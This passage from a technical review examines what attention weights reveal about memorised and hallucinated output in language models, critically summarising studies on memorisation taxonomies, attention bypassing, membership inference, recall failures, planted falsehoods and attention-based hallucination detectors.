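The last two rows have four classes, which makes the task harder, so the team rescaled the scores to put chance performance at 0 and perfect performance at 100 per cent. On this scale, the best three-class taxonomy scored 83.6 per cent and the best four-class taxonomy scored 63.7 per cent.

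The older taxonomy ranked low only because of its recollected class. Its other classes had F1 scores between 82 and 88 per cent, and its average of 79.6 per cent was higher than the 77.9 per cent of the four-class taxonomy that ranked first. The CNNs misclassified 18 per cent of recollected passages as reconstructed and 9 per cent as recited.

The winning taxonomy replaces "reconstructed" with a broader class of guessed passages, which either follow a template or have a continuation that overlaps heavily with the prompt. The team counted overlap as heavy if either of two ROUGE scores was at least 0.5. ROUGE-3 counts shared three-word sequences, while ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the continuation, with gaps allowed. Raising both thresholds to 0.6 hardly changed the result, but lowering them to 0.1 cut the lowest F1 to 74.4 per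 cent.

Dentan's team calls the remaining memorised passages "recall". They are verbatim, so in this report's terms they are memorised output, not recalled facts.

### What the CNNs may have learned

On average, the CNNs classified the passages as follows:

| True class | Labelled non-memorised | Labelled guessed | Labelled recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised | 89.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Guessed | 2.4% | 91.0% | 6.5% |
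| Recalled | 4.3% | 6.9% | 88.8% |

The high score for guessed text is weak evidence of a separate memory mechanism, because guessed passages are repetitive by definition and repetition produces diagonals in the attention weights. A program could identify these passages without a language model by comparing the prompt with the continuation.

The separation between recalled and non-memorised passages is more interesting, since neither class has to be repetitive. But Dentan and colleagues sampled passages at random within each class, so the classes may contain different kinds of text. In their published examples, the recalled passage comes from a news article with 783 copies and the non-memorised one from a philosophical text with two. The CNNs might partly be distinguishing widely copied web text from book prose. Comparing them with a classifier given only the words would show how much the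 attention weights add.

The non-memorised grids also show attention over the original continuation, which the model would not have written itself, whereas for memorised passages the original and the model's own output are the same. The test therefore doesn't quite match the task of classifying new output, where the only text available is what the model wrote.

The rarity of memorised passages would also cause problems. If 100 of 10,000 passages were memorised, a CNN with the error rates in the table would correctly flag about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 1,010 of the other 9,900. Only about one flagged passage in eleven would be memorised. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more memorised passages.

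None of the three classes consists of false statements, so a CNN trained on them would have to assign an invented birth date to one of them, and the experiment does not show which. If the pattern for recalled text mainly reflects confident prediction, invented text that the model predicts confidently could produce it too.

### Diagonals in lower layers, short-range attention in the last ones

To find out which parts of the grids the CNNs relied on, the team worked backwards from each classification. It used guided backpropagation, a method that estimates which points in the input would raise the score of a class. It then subtracted the average result for the other classes:

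C = B(true class) − average of B(other classes)

B is the estimate for one class. The subtraction removes features that help with every class, such as the main diagonal, where tokens attend to themselves. The team discarded negative values, multiplied the rest by the actual attention weights and averaged the results over many passages.

For guessed text in the 12-billion-parameter model, the attention weights had the most influence in layer 6. The important points formed diagonals connecting the continuation to the prompt, and layers 7 to 9 looked similar. In a list whose entries are 12 tokens long, for instance, token 40 attends to token 28 and token 41 to token 29. This pattern resembles the attention of an induction head.

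For recalled text, the influence peaked in the final layer, 36. The important points lay just below the main diagonal, meaning tokens attended to their immediate predecessors. Layers 31 to 35 showed the same pattern. For non-memorised text, the middle layers had the most influence.

Dentan and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves a few tokens by other means and uses the short-range attention to fill the gaps between them. If so, this attention reflects ordinary language ability rather than the retrieval itself. The method also shows what helps a CNN tell the classes apart, which may differ from what Pythia needs to write the text.

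### Why a verbatim match may be a guess

One guessed passage in the paper is a series of drawing commands that join R23 to Y3, R24 to Y4 and R25 to Y5. The corpus contains two copies, but a model could continue the series without having trained on either, by copying the command and counting. Another guessed passage is a list of library paths from a software build file. The older taxonomy classed it as recollected because it has five copies and no strict template, but its attention grid has the same diagonals as the grid for the drawing commands.

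A model can reproduce a predictable passage without having trained on it, so a match between its output and the passage is weaker evidence of training when the passage is easier to predict. If a model that never trained on a passage assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of the next 32 tokens, it completes the passage with a probability of 0.99³², or about 0.72. Even if memorising the passage made a match certain, the match would be only 1.4 times as likely with memorisation as without it. At 0.5 per token, the probability without memorisation is about 2 in 10 billion, so a match is very strong evidence that the model trained on the passage or a close copy.

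Guessed passages therefore distort comparisons of attention. A study that treats every extractable passage as memorised may find strong diagonals in the lower layers and attribute them to memorisation of the training data, even though they reflect copying from the prompt.

### Do models memorise rare passages?

Dentan's team also argues, based on the poor results for the recollected class, that memorisation of passages with only a few copies may be an illusion, because these passages look like either guessed or frequently repeated text. According to the team, Huang, Yang and Potts found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that most such passages have near-copies in the training data or follow templates that the older taxonomy misses. Eichin's results also suggest this, because the loss on recollected passages fell, probably before Pythia had trained on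 most of them.

The attention evidence alone is not enough to support this conclusion. Two passages can produce similar attention grids even when the MLPs process them differently, and merging the heads in a layer hides differences between the heads. Nguyen's small models memorised some random sequences after a single exposure, when no near-copy or template could have helped.

The team also claims that attention does not differ meaningfully between passages with few copies and passages with many. Yet the CNNs scored 80.8 per cent, far above chance, on the taxonomy that divides memorised passages only by whether they have more than five copies, so they evidently found something that varies with the number of copies. This could be the type of text rather than a memory mechanism, because code and templates may be more common among the rarer passages. The score fell to 69.4 per cent when the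 dividing line was 1,000 copies, which fits the view that further repetition changes attention less.

### Early layers, late layers or many places

Researchers disagree about where models store memorised text. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr et al., 2024) reports larger gradients for memorised passages in the lower layers and identifies an attention head there that is strongly associated with memorisation. Later papers summarise this work differently. Dentan's team emphasises the head, while *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal, 2025) states that Stoehr's team could not trace memorisation to any one part of the model.

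Huang's team argues for a distributed process, which would mean that no single place holds the whole paragraph. In their account, certain token sequences in the prompt act as triggers, and the vectors at those positions in the lower layers encode a few influential tokens of the continuation. The model uses its general language ability to produce the remaining tokens.

Menta's team instead locates memorisation mainly in the attention of the deeper layers. Its evidence comes from replacing the attention weights in every head of a chosen layer with the identity matrix, so that each position attended only to itself. The team left the value matrices and MLPs unchanged. A simpler intervention, setting the whole attention output to zero, made the models write gibberish.

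The experiment covered two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. For each family, the team used 15,000 passages, and every model in the family could complete more than 90 per cent of them. The Pythia test used 32-token prompts and 32-token continuations, and the GPT-Neo test used 150-token prompts and 50-token continuations. The team also measured general ability on five benchmarks, including ARC-Easy (school science questions), PIQA (practical problems with two possible answers) and Wikitext (prediction of ordinary text).

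| Attention bypassed in | Memorised passages | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Almost none completed | Near chance, often incoherent text |
| One layer in the last quarter | Clearly fewer completed | Little or no loss |
| Every layer in one quarter of the model | Almost none completed | Smallest loss for the last quarter |

Bypassing a single late layer had less effect in larger models. It reduced performance more on language tasks, such as predicting the last word of a story, than on reasoning tasks. Menta explains in a summary of the work that the team bypassed all the heads in a layer together because testing each one would have taken too much computation. The results therefore cannot show whether one or two heads in a late layer are responsible for the effect.

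Bypassing attention weights in the last quarter of the layers stopped much of the recitation of memorised passages and left most other abilities intact. Unlike ablation, bypassing changes only where the heads attend, so this result is the most direct evidence so far that attention weights affect memorised output in a trained model.

### How specific is the effect?

Slight damage to a model can be enough to eliminate an exact match. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 0.999 completes 32 in a row about 97 per cent of the time, but at 0.95 per token this falls to 19 per cent. A multiple-choice benchmark might not detect such a small loss of precision. Menta's team also counted individual matching tokens, and this score fell as well, so the strictness of the exact-match test does not fully explain the result. The model became only slightly worse at predicting Wikitext, which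 also suggests an effect beyond general damage.

Text that a model can guess without having memorised it would be a stricter control for both Menta's attention bypass and Eichin's single-head ablation. Menta used only passages that models of every size could complete, which probably favours templates and very common boilerplate. The case for memory would be much stronger if bypassing attention in late layers stopped a model from completing passages it cannot guess but did not affect numbered lists and other guessable text.

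Some recitation may also fail because bypassing adds unusual vectors, rather than because it cuts off the earlier text. In the earlier example of a head with a strong attention sink, the head's output has a length of at most 0.245. Bypassing sends all the attention to the current token, whose value vector has length 2, so the output becomes about eight times as long. By Xu's measure, more than half the heads in the finished Pythia 1B model are sinks.

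Menta and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the difference between early and late layers. For one layer, they limit the change in the last token's vector v:

‖v(bypassed) − v‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + error

Here α is the attention that the token already gives to itself, M is the greatest distance between its vector and any other token's, and W is a linear approximation of the MLP. If the token already attends mostly to itself, bypassing can change little. A second theorem shows that later layers can amplify the change, so an early bypass can do more harm. Because these limits apply to any text, they help explain why early bypassing ruins a model but not why late bypassing should affect memorised passages in particular. The theorems also assume that the MLP processes the output of the attention heads in the same layer, which is not the case in Pythia.

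After a late bypass, the models still wrote coherent and plausible continuations. The team did not check whether the claims in these continuations were true or supported by the training data. Changing attention may have replaced memorised text with ungrounded text in some cases, but the results are not enough to establish this.

### Can guessed and recalled text explain the disagreement?

Dentan's team proposes that the conflicting studies examined different kinds of text. They found that 54 per cent of the passages in Stoehr's dataset are code, which is often repetitive and easy to guess. The lower-layer head might therefore mainly help the model guess text, while recall would depend more on the last layers. This would explain why bypassing the last layers reduces recitation. The CNNs relied most on the middle layers to identify non-memorised text, so the team suggests that general ability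 depends more on those layers and remains when the last layers are bypassed.

The proposal is plausible, but Dentan's team did not ablate or alter anything in Pythia, which it lists as a limitation. The team also did not test whether Stoehr's head matters less for the 46 per cent of passages that are not code. Menta's results cannot provide the missing evidence, because that team did not separate guessed from recalled passages.

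Eichin's experiments are evidence against a clean division. Their sample probably contained little text that the model could easily guess, yet the lower layers mattered most for the memorised passages. Lower layers evidently matter for some text that a model cannot easily guess, although the single head that recitation depended on in the 1-billion-parameter model may have no counterpart in the larger models that Dentan's team studied.

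Studies disagree about where memorisation is located partly because they define location differently. A large gradient shows that changing a parameter would affect the loss on a passage. Bypassing shows whether a model needs a layer's normal attention pattern, and a CNN shows whether that pattern differs between classes. If lower layers recognise a trigger and upper layers turn the retrieved information into exact words, recitation needs both, and intervening in either could stop it.

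A model may also need different components to start reciting a passage than to continue it. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) looked for circuits, small sets of connected components that carry out a task. It found that circuits that start a memorised passage could also keep it going, but circuits that only keep it going could not start it. In a 32-token continuation, the model starts once and continues 31 times, so an average over the whole attention grid mostly reflects continuing. The short-range pattern in Pythia's last layers may belong to that stage.

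A direct test would be to bypass attention in the lower layers and the upper layers separately, using guessed and recalled passages matched for length and initial loss. On Dentan's account, bypassing the lower layers should damage guessed text more, and bypassing the upper layers should damage recalled text more. The lower-layer bypass would have to be mild, perhaps limited to a few heads, because bypassing a whole early layer ruins all output.

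### Inferring training data from attention

Membership inference means determining whether a text was in a model's training data, even if the model cannot recite it. If attention can be used to determine membership, it might also help identify output that comes from training text.

In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to infer whether a text was in a model's training data, using two sets of measurements of the model's attention weights. The method requires access to the model's internals but not to the training data.

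The "transitional" measurements compare the attention grid of each head with that of the head with the same number in the next layer. One of them uses the centre of a token's attention:

cᵢ = Σⱼ j αᵢⱼ

If a token's attention is split equally between positions 10 and 20, its centre is 15. If the head with the same number in the next layer attends only to position 20, the centre moves by 5. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so this shift is more useful as an identifying pattern and has no obvious meaning for how the model processes the text.

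The "perturbed" measurements record how attention changes when the researchers drop tokens, replace them or put an unrelated passage in front.

The team reports results as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. On WikiMIA, a benchmark of Wikipedia passages, the transitional measurements had an average AUC of 0.99 across five models for 32-token passages. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of outside texts, the classifier found 87 per cent of the training texts. For 128-token passages, the AUC was 0.95 and the classifier found 49 per cent of the training texts.

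A second benchmark, MIMIR, contains several kinds of text from the Pile. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the AUCs were:

| Text | Transitional attention | Perturbed attention | Perplexity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| General web pages | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Hacker News | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| arXiv papers | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| PubMed papers | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
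| GitHub code | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Generated maths problems | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

On the first three kinds of text, attention weights from unaltered input were hardly better than perplexity, which depends only on the model's output probabilities. Measurements that used perturbed input gave a gain of 0.10 to 0.17.

### Are the two groups of texts comparable?

A classifier can score well at separating training texts from new ones without detecting any trace of training if the two groups differ in other ways. When a model's training data is secret, researchers can be most confident that a text is new if it was written after training ended, but such texts tend to mention later events. Zaree and colleagues use the labels supplied with the benchmarks, and they don't mention matching the groups by topic or date in their description of the experimental setup.

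The same transitional measurements on the same Pythia model of 6.9 billion parameters gave an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA's 32-token passages but only 0.61 on the Wikipedia part of MIMIR. Passage length can't explain much of this gap, because the AUC on WikiMIA was still 0.93 at 128 tokens. The AUC seems to depend more on how the benchmark's creators chose the texts than on whether training leaves a trace in attention.

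Model size also had little effect. The perturbed AUC on Wikipedia text was 0.74, 0.73 and 0.73 for models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although larger Pythia models memorise more. Training on deduplicated text changed the AUC by at most about 0.03 in the two kinds of text for which Zaree's team reports it, and the team concludes that deduplication is a weak defence. The result would be the same if the classifier were detecting differences in topic or style, which deduplication does not remove.

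The comparison with other methods is also uneven. The classifier was trained on labelled examples from each benchmark and tested on held-out examples from the same benchmark. Simple methods such as perplexity give each text one score, without any training on how the groups differ.

The direction of the attention effect is also unclear. In OPT-6.7B, another open model, attention was more concentrated on training texts than on new texts. The team measured concentration as the distance from uniform attention, which is the logarithm of the number of positions minus the attention entropy. A stronger sink would also raise this measure. When the team dropped seven tokens, attention to training texts generally changed more than attention to new texts, but elsewhere the paper describes attention to training texts as more stable under such changes. A classifier can use either pattern, so its accuracy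 does not show which is correct. Zawalski's team also saw sharper attention after fine-tuning on a benchmark, but the cause is uncertain.

Zaree's team found usable information in every layer of Pythia-1.4B, and combining all the layers worked best. This doesn't support the idea that memory has a single location, although differences in topic or style would probably also show up throughout the network.

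Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, combined attention patterns with the vectors inside the model and reached an average AUC of 0.85 on common benchmarks, but the combined score does not show how much attention contributed. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that even strong methods stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Randomness in training also made many decisions about individual texts as unreliable as a coin toss. An AUC of 0.99 is so far above 0.7 that researchers should confirm the groups of texts are well matched before attributing it to memory.

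The Hubble models could provide such groups. Because Wei and colleagues randomised the number of copies of each passage, topic and date should not differ systematically between the groups. If a classifier could still use attention weights to separate passages with no copies from passages with one or four, the weights would reflect training on those passages. Running the extraction test on the same passages would show whether this effect appears before a model can recite them.

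## Attention when a trained model gives a false answer

Most research on attention and false answers compares right answers with wrong ones, using a reference such as a public database of facts to tell them apart. The wrong answers can therefore include both myths the model learned and claims it made up.

### Two ways for recall to fail

In the recall circuit that Zucchet and colleagues relied on, MLPs retrieve facts about a subject, and attention heads in later layers carry the requested fact to the answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested which step fails when a model answers wrongly, using Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J models with 6 to 7 billion parameters.

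Two invented examples illustrate the failures:

- Missing knowledge: a user asks where a minor provincial architect was born. The MLPs retrieve almost nothing about the name, and the model answers "London", a common birthplace. If no training document gives the birthplace, the answer is ungrounded.
- Wrong selection: a user asks for the capital of Australia. The MLPs retrieve Canberra, Sydney and other things connected with Australia, but the later attention layers promote Sydney. The model has misused something it learned, namely that Sydney is an important Australian city.

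The second answer may also be ungrounded, since the training data might never include the claim that Sydney is the capital, but the link between the two names does come from that data. In the first case, the training data may still contain the fact that the model lacks, because a model can train on a document without storing its contents. Pythia's data is public, but the team did not search it.

The experiment used about 80,000 prompts that end just before the answer, such as "The capital city of France is". The team counted an answer as a hallucination if the model's most probable capitalised token did not match the start of the right answer.

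The team sorted the errors with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final step to a vector from inside the model to score every token in the vocabulary. They applied it to each layer's MLP output at the last token of the subject. If the right answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, the team assumed that the model had retrieved it and classed the error as a failure of selection. The team attributed all other errors to missing knowledge.

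| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from missing knowledge | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors from wrong selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The test for retrieval is fairly easy to pass by chance. Llama-2 has 32 layers, and if the right answer had a random, independent rank in each, the probability that it would reach the top 1 per cent at least once would be 1 − 0.99³², or about 28 per cent. Ranks in neighbouring layers are related, which lowers this figure, but common answers such as the names of countries may rank highly for almost any subject. Some errors in the selection group may therefore involve no stored fact. Yu's team also warns that the logit lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

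### What the later attention layers contribute

In both groups of errors, the output of the attention layers failed to favour the right answer over other things connected with the subject. The team measured this as

score = a · (e_right − ē_other)

Here a is a layer's attention output at the last token of the prompt, e_right is the vector the model uses to compute the right answer's logit, and ē_other is the average of these vectors for the tokens the MLPs had promoted most. The score was higher when the model answered correctly, but it did not distinguish the two kinds of error. It also cannot serve as a detector, because calculating it requires the right answer.

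To test for causes, the team added random noise to the subject's embeddings and kept the noise that moved the model towards the right answer. It then swapped individual MLP and attention outputs between the noisy and original runs. The largest effects came from lower-layer MLPs at the subject for missing knowledge, and from upper-layer attention outputs just before the answer for wrong selection.

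This is causal evidence that the two groups differ, but it does not show that heads attended to the wrong word. A head could put all its weight on "Australia" and still pass on "Sydney" through its value vectors. The paper's rule for choosing noise is also loose, because as written it allows cases where the wrong answer is still up to 2.7 times as probable as the right one.

Other measurements only partly support the division. Noise failed to correct 86 per cent of the missing-knowledge errors on average, but only 45 per cent of the selection errors. This fits the idea that the model was close to giving the right answer when it made a selection error. The paper claims that models are less certain when knowledge is missing, but its figures show the opposite, with an average output entropy of 4.54 for missing knowledge and 4.76 for wrong selection.

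Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the models to raise the right answer's score in the MLP outputs and to favour it over the wrong answer in the attention outputs. On reworded versions of the questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, accuracy reached 47.6 per cent, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also kept 95.5 per cent of its earlier right answers, compared with 82.3 per cent. But the training supplied the missing answers and acted on the MLPs and attention together, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from correcting attention.

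### Weak attention to the key terms of a question

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) measured attention weights directly in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts. They treated each question as a set of constraints that a right answer must meet. For example, a question about a basketball player's year of birth has one constraint, the player's name, while a request for a book by a certain author from a certain period has two.

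For every head, the team recorded how much attention the last position before the answer gave to the constraint. If the constraint had several tokens, they used the highest weight among them, because the informative part of a name is not always at the end. With "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

When the models answered correctly, they generally attended more to the constraint. The team also compared pairs of models on the same questions about basketball players. When only the larger model answered correctly, it tended to attend relatively more to the player's name than the smaller one did. But the models attended strongly to the name in some wrong answers too, so weak attention cannot explain every error.

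The team's detector, SAT Probe, estimates the probability that an answer is right from these weights alone:

P(right) = σ(Σ wₗₕ Aₗₕ + b)

Aₗₕ is the attention that head h in layer l gives to the constraint. Training on labelled examples sets the coefficients wₗₕ and b, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the sum covers 5,120 heads.

The next table gives results for that model as AUC, which here measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. "Separate" means the team trained one probe for each type of question, and "shared" means it trained a single probe on all seven types.

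| Question | Output probability | Attention, separate | Attention, shared | Probability and attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Headquarters location | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
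| Citizenship | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mother tongue | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Attention contains information about whether an answer is right, but it predicted correctness better than the model's own output probability on only two of the seven question types, and worse on four. Combining the two measures improved on the probability alone for five types and made no difference for the other two, so they do not contain exactly the same information.

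The probe may have scored high on mother-tongue questions by recognising the kind of name in each question, which thousands of attention weights could reveal. These questions have few plausible answers. If the model usually got French speakers right and others wrong, the probe could predict which answers were correct by recognising French names. The team did not test this.

Another possible explanation is how often a name occurs in the training data. The team used the number of Wikidata links to a player's page as a rough measure of popularity, and models were more accurate about popular players. The attention weights predicted this popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, so weak attention may partly reflect a name's rarity. Popularity alone predicted errors less well than the separate attention probes did, although for the 70-billion-parameter model on football teams the scores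 were almost equal, at 0.76 for popularity and 0.77 for attention. Rarity need not weaken attention, however, since in Zucchet's small model average attention to a name was about the same whether or not the model had trained on the person.

The probe has two advantages over output probability. For the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers usually predicted errors about as well as those from all layers, so a program could stop a failing answer early. The probe can also assess each constraint separately. In requests for books, its AUC on the largest model was 0.85 for whether the answer had the right author and 0.82 for whether it had the right date. The AUC was only 0.60 for whether a named person had won a Nobel Prize.

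### False answers that resemble recall

The experiment in *Attention Satisfies* only observed attention and did not manipulate it. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), offer a possible mechanism for the weak attention. They found directions in a model's internal vectors, called features, some of which respond to familiar names and others to unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the feature for unfamiliar names disrupted the attention of later heads that normally carry facts away from the name. By changing such features, the researchers could also make a chat model decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

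This is evidence that a model's representation of whether a name is familiar can affect its attention and answers. But changing a feature changes the whole vector at that position, so it may also affect the answer through the MLPs.

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) challenges the idea that a model's internal state distinguishes false answers from right ones. It divides false answers by whether they depend on what the model has learned about the subject. Those that do go through the same recall process as right answers, and their vectors inside the model overlap with those of right answers. Only false answers that don't depend on this knowledge have clearly different vectors.

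The studies seem to disagree partly because they compare different things. Ferrando's team compares familiar names with unfamiliar ones, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues compare right answers with all wrong ones. If most errors in a test concern obscure people, weak attention to the name will identify many of them. If most are errors like "Sydney", the model may attend strongly to a familiar name and still be wrong. That would also explain the wrong answers with strong attention in the Llama-2 experiments.

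The studies still disagree about what an internal signal means. *Attention Satisfies* treats attention to a constraint as a sign that the answer will satisfy it. According to the 2025 paper, internal signals show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. Measuring attention to the name separately for Yu's two groups of errors would help test this. If the 2025 paper is right, attention should be weak when knowledge is missing and close to normal when the model selects the wrong fact.

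### Recall in models without attention

Comparing transformers with language models that have no attention is a more drastic test of attention's role. Mamba, a family of such models, uses a state-space design, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), Sadi, Tasin and Naeem compared Mamba with the transformer family Pythia, using five pairs of models of similar size. Both families were trained on the same corpus and divide text into the same tokens.

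The researchers gave the largest pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions about mostly obscure facts. Each model answered three correctly, and on 182 questions both gave false answers. The researchers conclude that removing attention does not change how often a model fails to recall rare facts, but acknowledge that accuracy so close to zero could hide a smaller role for attention.

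A model that gets 3 of 200 questions right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 0.3 and 4.3 per cent. One model could therefore be several times as accurate as the other without this test detecting the difference.

The overlap in errors is also not evidence that the two models fail for the same reason, because it is what chance would produce. Out of 200 questions, Pythia gave 187 false answers and Mamba 195. On the rest, they were right, declined to answer or produced unusable text. If their errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 187 × 195 / 200, or about 182. The overlap counts every question that both models got wrong, whether or not they gave the same wrong answer.

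A second test from the same study avoids the problem of near-zero accuracy by using 111 better-known facts, including capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and famous books' authors. The researchers first asked for each fact without supporting text, then placed a false version in a text and asked again. The next table leaves out the smallest pair, which often failed to read the text.

| Parameters (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known, out of 111 | Planted falsehood repeated, out of 666 |
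|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 |

Mamba recalled more of these facts in every pair, so a model can evidently recall facts without attention. The comparison does not show that attention harms recall, because the two families also differ in their training settings and other parts of their design. But the result fits Zucchet's experiment with a recurrent network, which learned facts in the same three phases as a transformer. Mamba also gave many false answers, so these do not require attention either.

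### Repeating a falsehood from the prompt

The two families differed much more in how often they repeated a falsehood planted in the text. For example, a text might give Sydney as Australia's capital among unrelated true statements. Pythia almost always repeated the falsehood. Mamba did so less often, at rates ranging from 28 per cent at 1.4 billion parameters to 85 per cent at 2.8 billion.

Mamba had learned more facts, but that does not explain the gap. With 31-line texts and only facts that both 2.8-billion-parameter models had learned, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. The larger Mamba models could also generally retrieve facts from the text. When the text contained a true fact that the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba had not learned, the model gave that fact in 7 of 8 cases, though this is a very small sample.

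Mamba may still read a line less reliably when the line conflicts with a stored fact. In the 31-line texts, Mamba repeated the falsehood in 86.5 per cent of cases when the falsehood came last, but in only 63.1 per cent when it was in the middle. Pythia's rate stayed above 93 per cent in all positions. Mamba's apparent resistance to false information could therefore be partly due to a weaker ability to find it.

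The prompt also began with two worked examples that included an instruction to answer only from the text. A model that repeated the planted falsehood was therefore following the prompt correctly, and Mamba's true answers partly reflect a failure to follow it. Because the false answer has support in the prompt, it is more like text copied by an induction head than an invented birth date. The experiment shows that models with and without attention can use a prompt differently, but it provides little evidence about ungrounded output.

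In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues tested how one false claim affects the next. They took 111 answers from three instruction-tuned models in which a wrong fact led to further claims, and replaced that wrong fact with the right one. Among the 106 cases in which the model continued, the share with later errors fell from 92.5 to 48.1 per cent. Replacing the original error with a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, with no detectable difference between the two.

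When the researchers asked for the 111 facts separately, the models got only two right. The researchers interpret this as missing knowledge. Yu's work suggests that a model could instead have stored the right answer but selected the wrong one both times. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the output alone.

### Memorised translations and hallucinated ones

Research on machine translation links memorisation and hallucination more directly. In translation, a hallucination is an output with little or no relation to the source sentence, so it lacks support in the prompt. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) studied a small German-to-English transformer with 42 million parameters. One part of the model processes the German sentence, and the other attends to it while generating the English one.

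They trained the model ten times, each time on a random selection of sentence pairs, and calculated a memorisation value for each pair:

value = average score with the pair in training − average score without it

The score measures how closely the model's translation matches the reference. If the score averages 0.9 when the model has trained on the sentence pair and 0.3 when it has not, the value is the difference, 0.6. A sentence that the model translates well either way has a value near zero. Subtracting the second average removes much of the guessed text that complicates extraction tests, but a high value does not require a word-for-word match.

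The team then put a common word in front of each German sentence. The translation changed almost completely for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences and for 1 of 100 others chosen at random. The gap was much smaller, 8 against 4, when the team measured memorisation by counting only exact matches with the reference.

The memorised sentences also had different attention patterns in the last layer of the part that writes the translation:

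| Attention to the source sentence | Memorised | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 1.85 | 2.70 |
| Average weight on the last token | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Attention was more concentrated for memorised sentences than for the comparison sentences, and more of it went to the end of the source. Raunak and colleagues note that earlier studies found similarly deficient attention in hallucinated translations. Their figures do not include hallucinated translations, so the similarity depends on comparing different studies. They also do not mention matching the two groups for sentence length, which affects attention entropy. The extra weight on the last token could be an attention sink.

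If both kinds of output do have concentrated attention, a researcher cannot use low entropy to tell which kind a model has produced. A single output can also be both memorised and ungrounded. In another experiment, the team paired 21 English sentences with unrelated German ones and repeated each English sentence 1,000 times in the training data. It then counted how many hallucinated translations exactly matched a training sentence. Such a translation is memorised word for word but has no support in the sentence the model was supposed to translate.

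### Training only the attention patterns

Few experiments on trained models produce false answers that are certain to be ungrounded. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) produced such answers by teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 1,600 invented identifiers, each with its own five-digit code, and then asking it about identifiers that had no code.

The researchers trained small sets of additional parameters, called adapters, in different parts of the model. An adapter on the query and key matrices directly changes only where heads attend, while one on the value matrices changes what they pass on. With 53 different ways of asking for a code, the results were:

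| Part of the model trained | Learned codes recalled | Codes read from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 12% | 95% |
| Values | 53% | 53% |
| MLPs | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

Changes to attention patterns alone were not enough for reliable recall. But when training used only one wording of the question, every adapter, including the one that changed only queries and keys, could produce almost all the codes. All of them then failed almost completely on reworded questions. Attention patterns can therefore be enough for a model to memorise answers to one fixed prompt format, even though recall in varied wording depended much more on the MLPs.

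The original model correctly declined to give codes for identifiers it had never seen, but it invented codes when fitted with any of the adapters. This is causal evidence that changing only the queries and keys can turn a refusal into an ungrounded answer. However, the adapters' training data contained no examples of refusing, so the model may have learned to answer every such question with a five-digit code. Changing the values or MLPs had the same effect, so attention patterns are only one possible cause.

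### Detecting false answers from attention or hidden states

SAT Probe needs someone to mark the key terms in a question, but other attention-based detectors do not. For example, *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats the attention grid as a network of connected tokens and passes numbers that summarise the network's structure to a classifier.

Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare a head's average attention to the supplied text with its average attention to what the model has already written:

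lookback ratio = supplied text / (supplied text + the model's own text)

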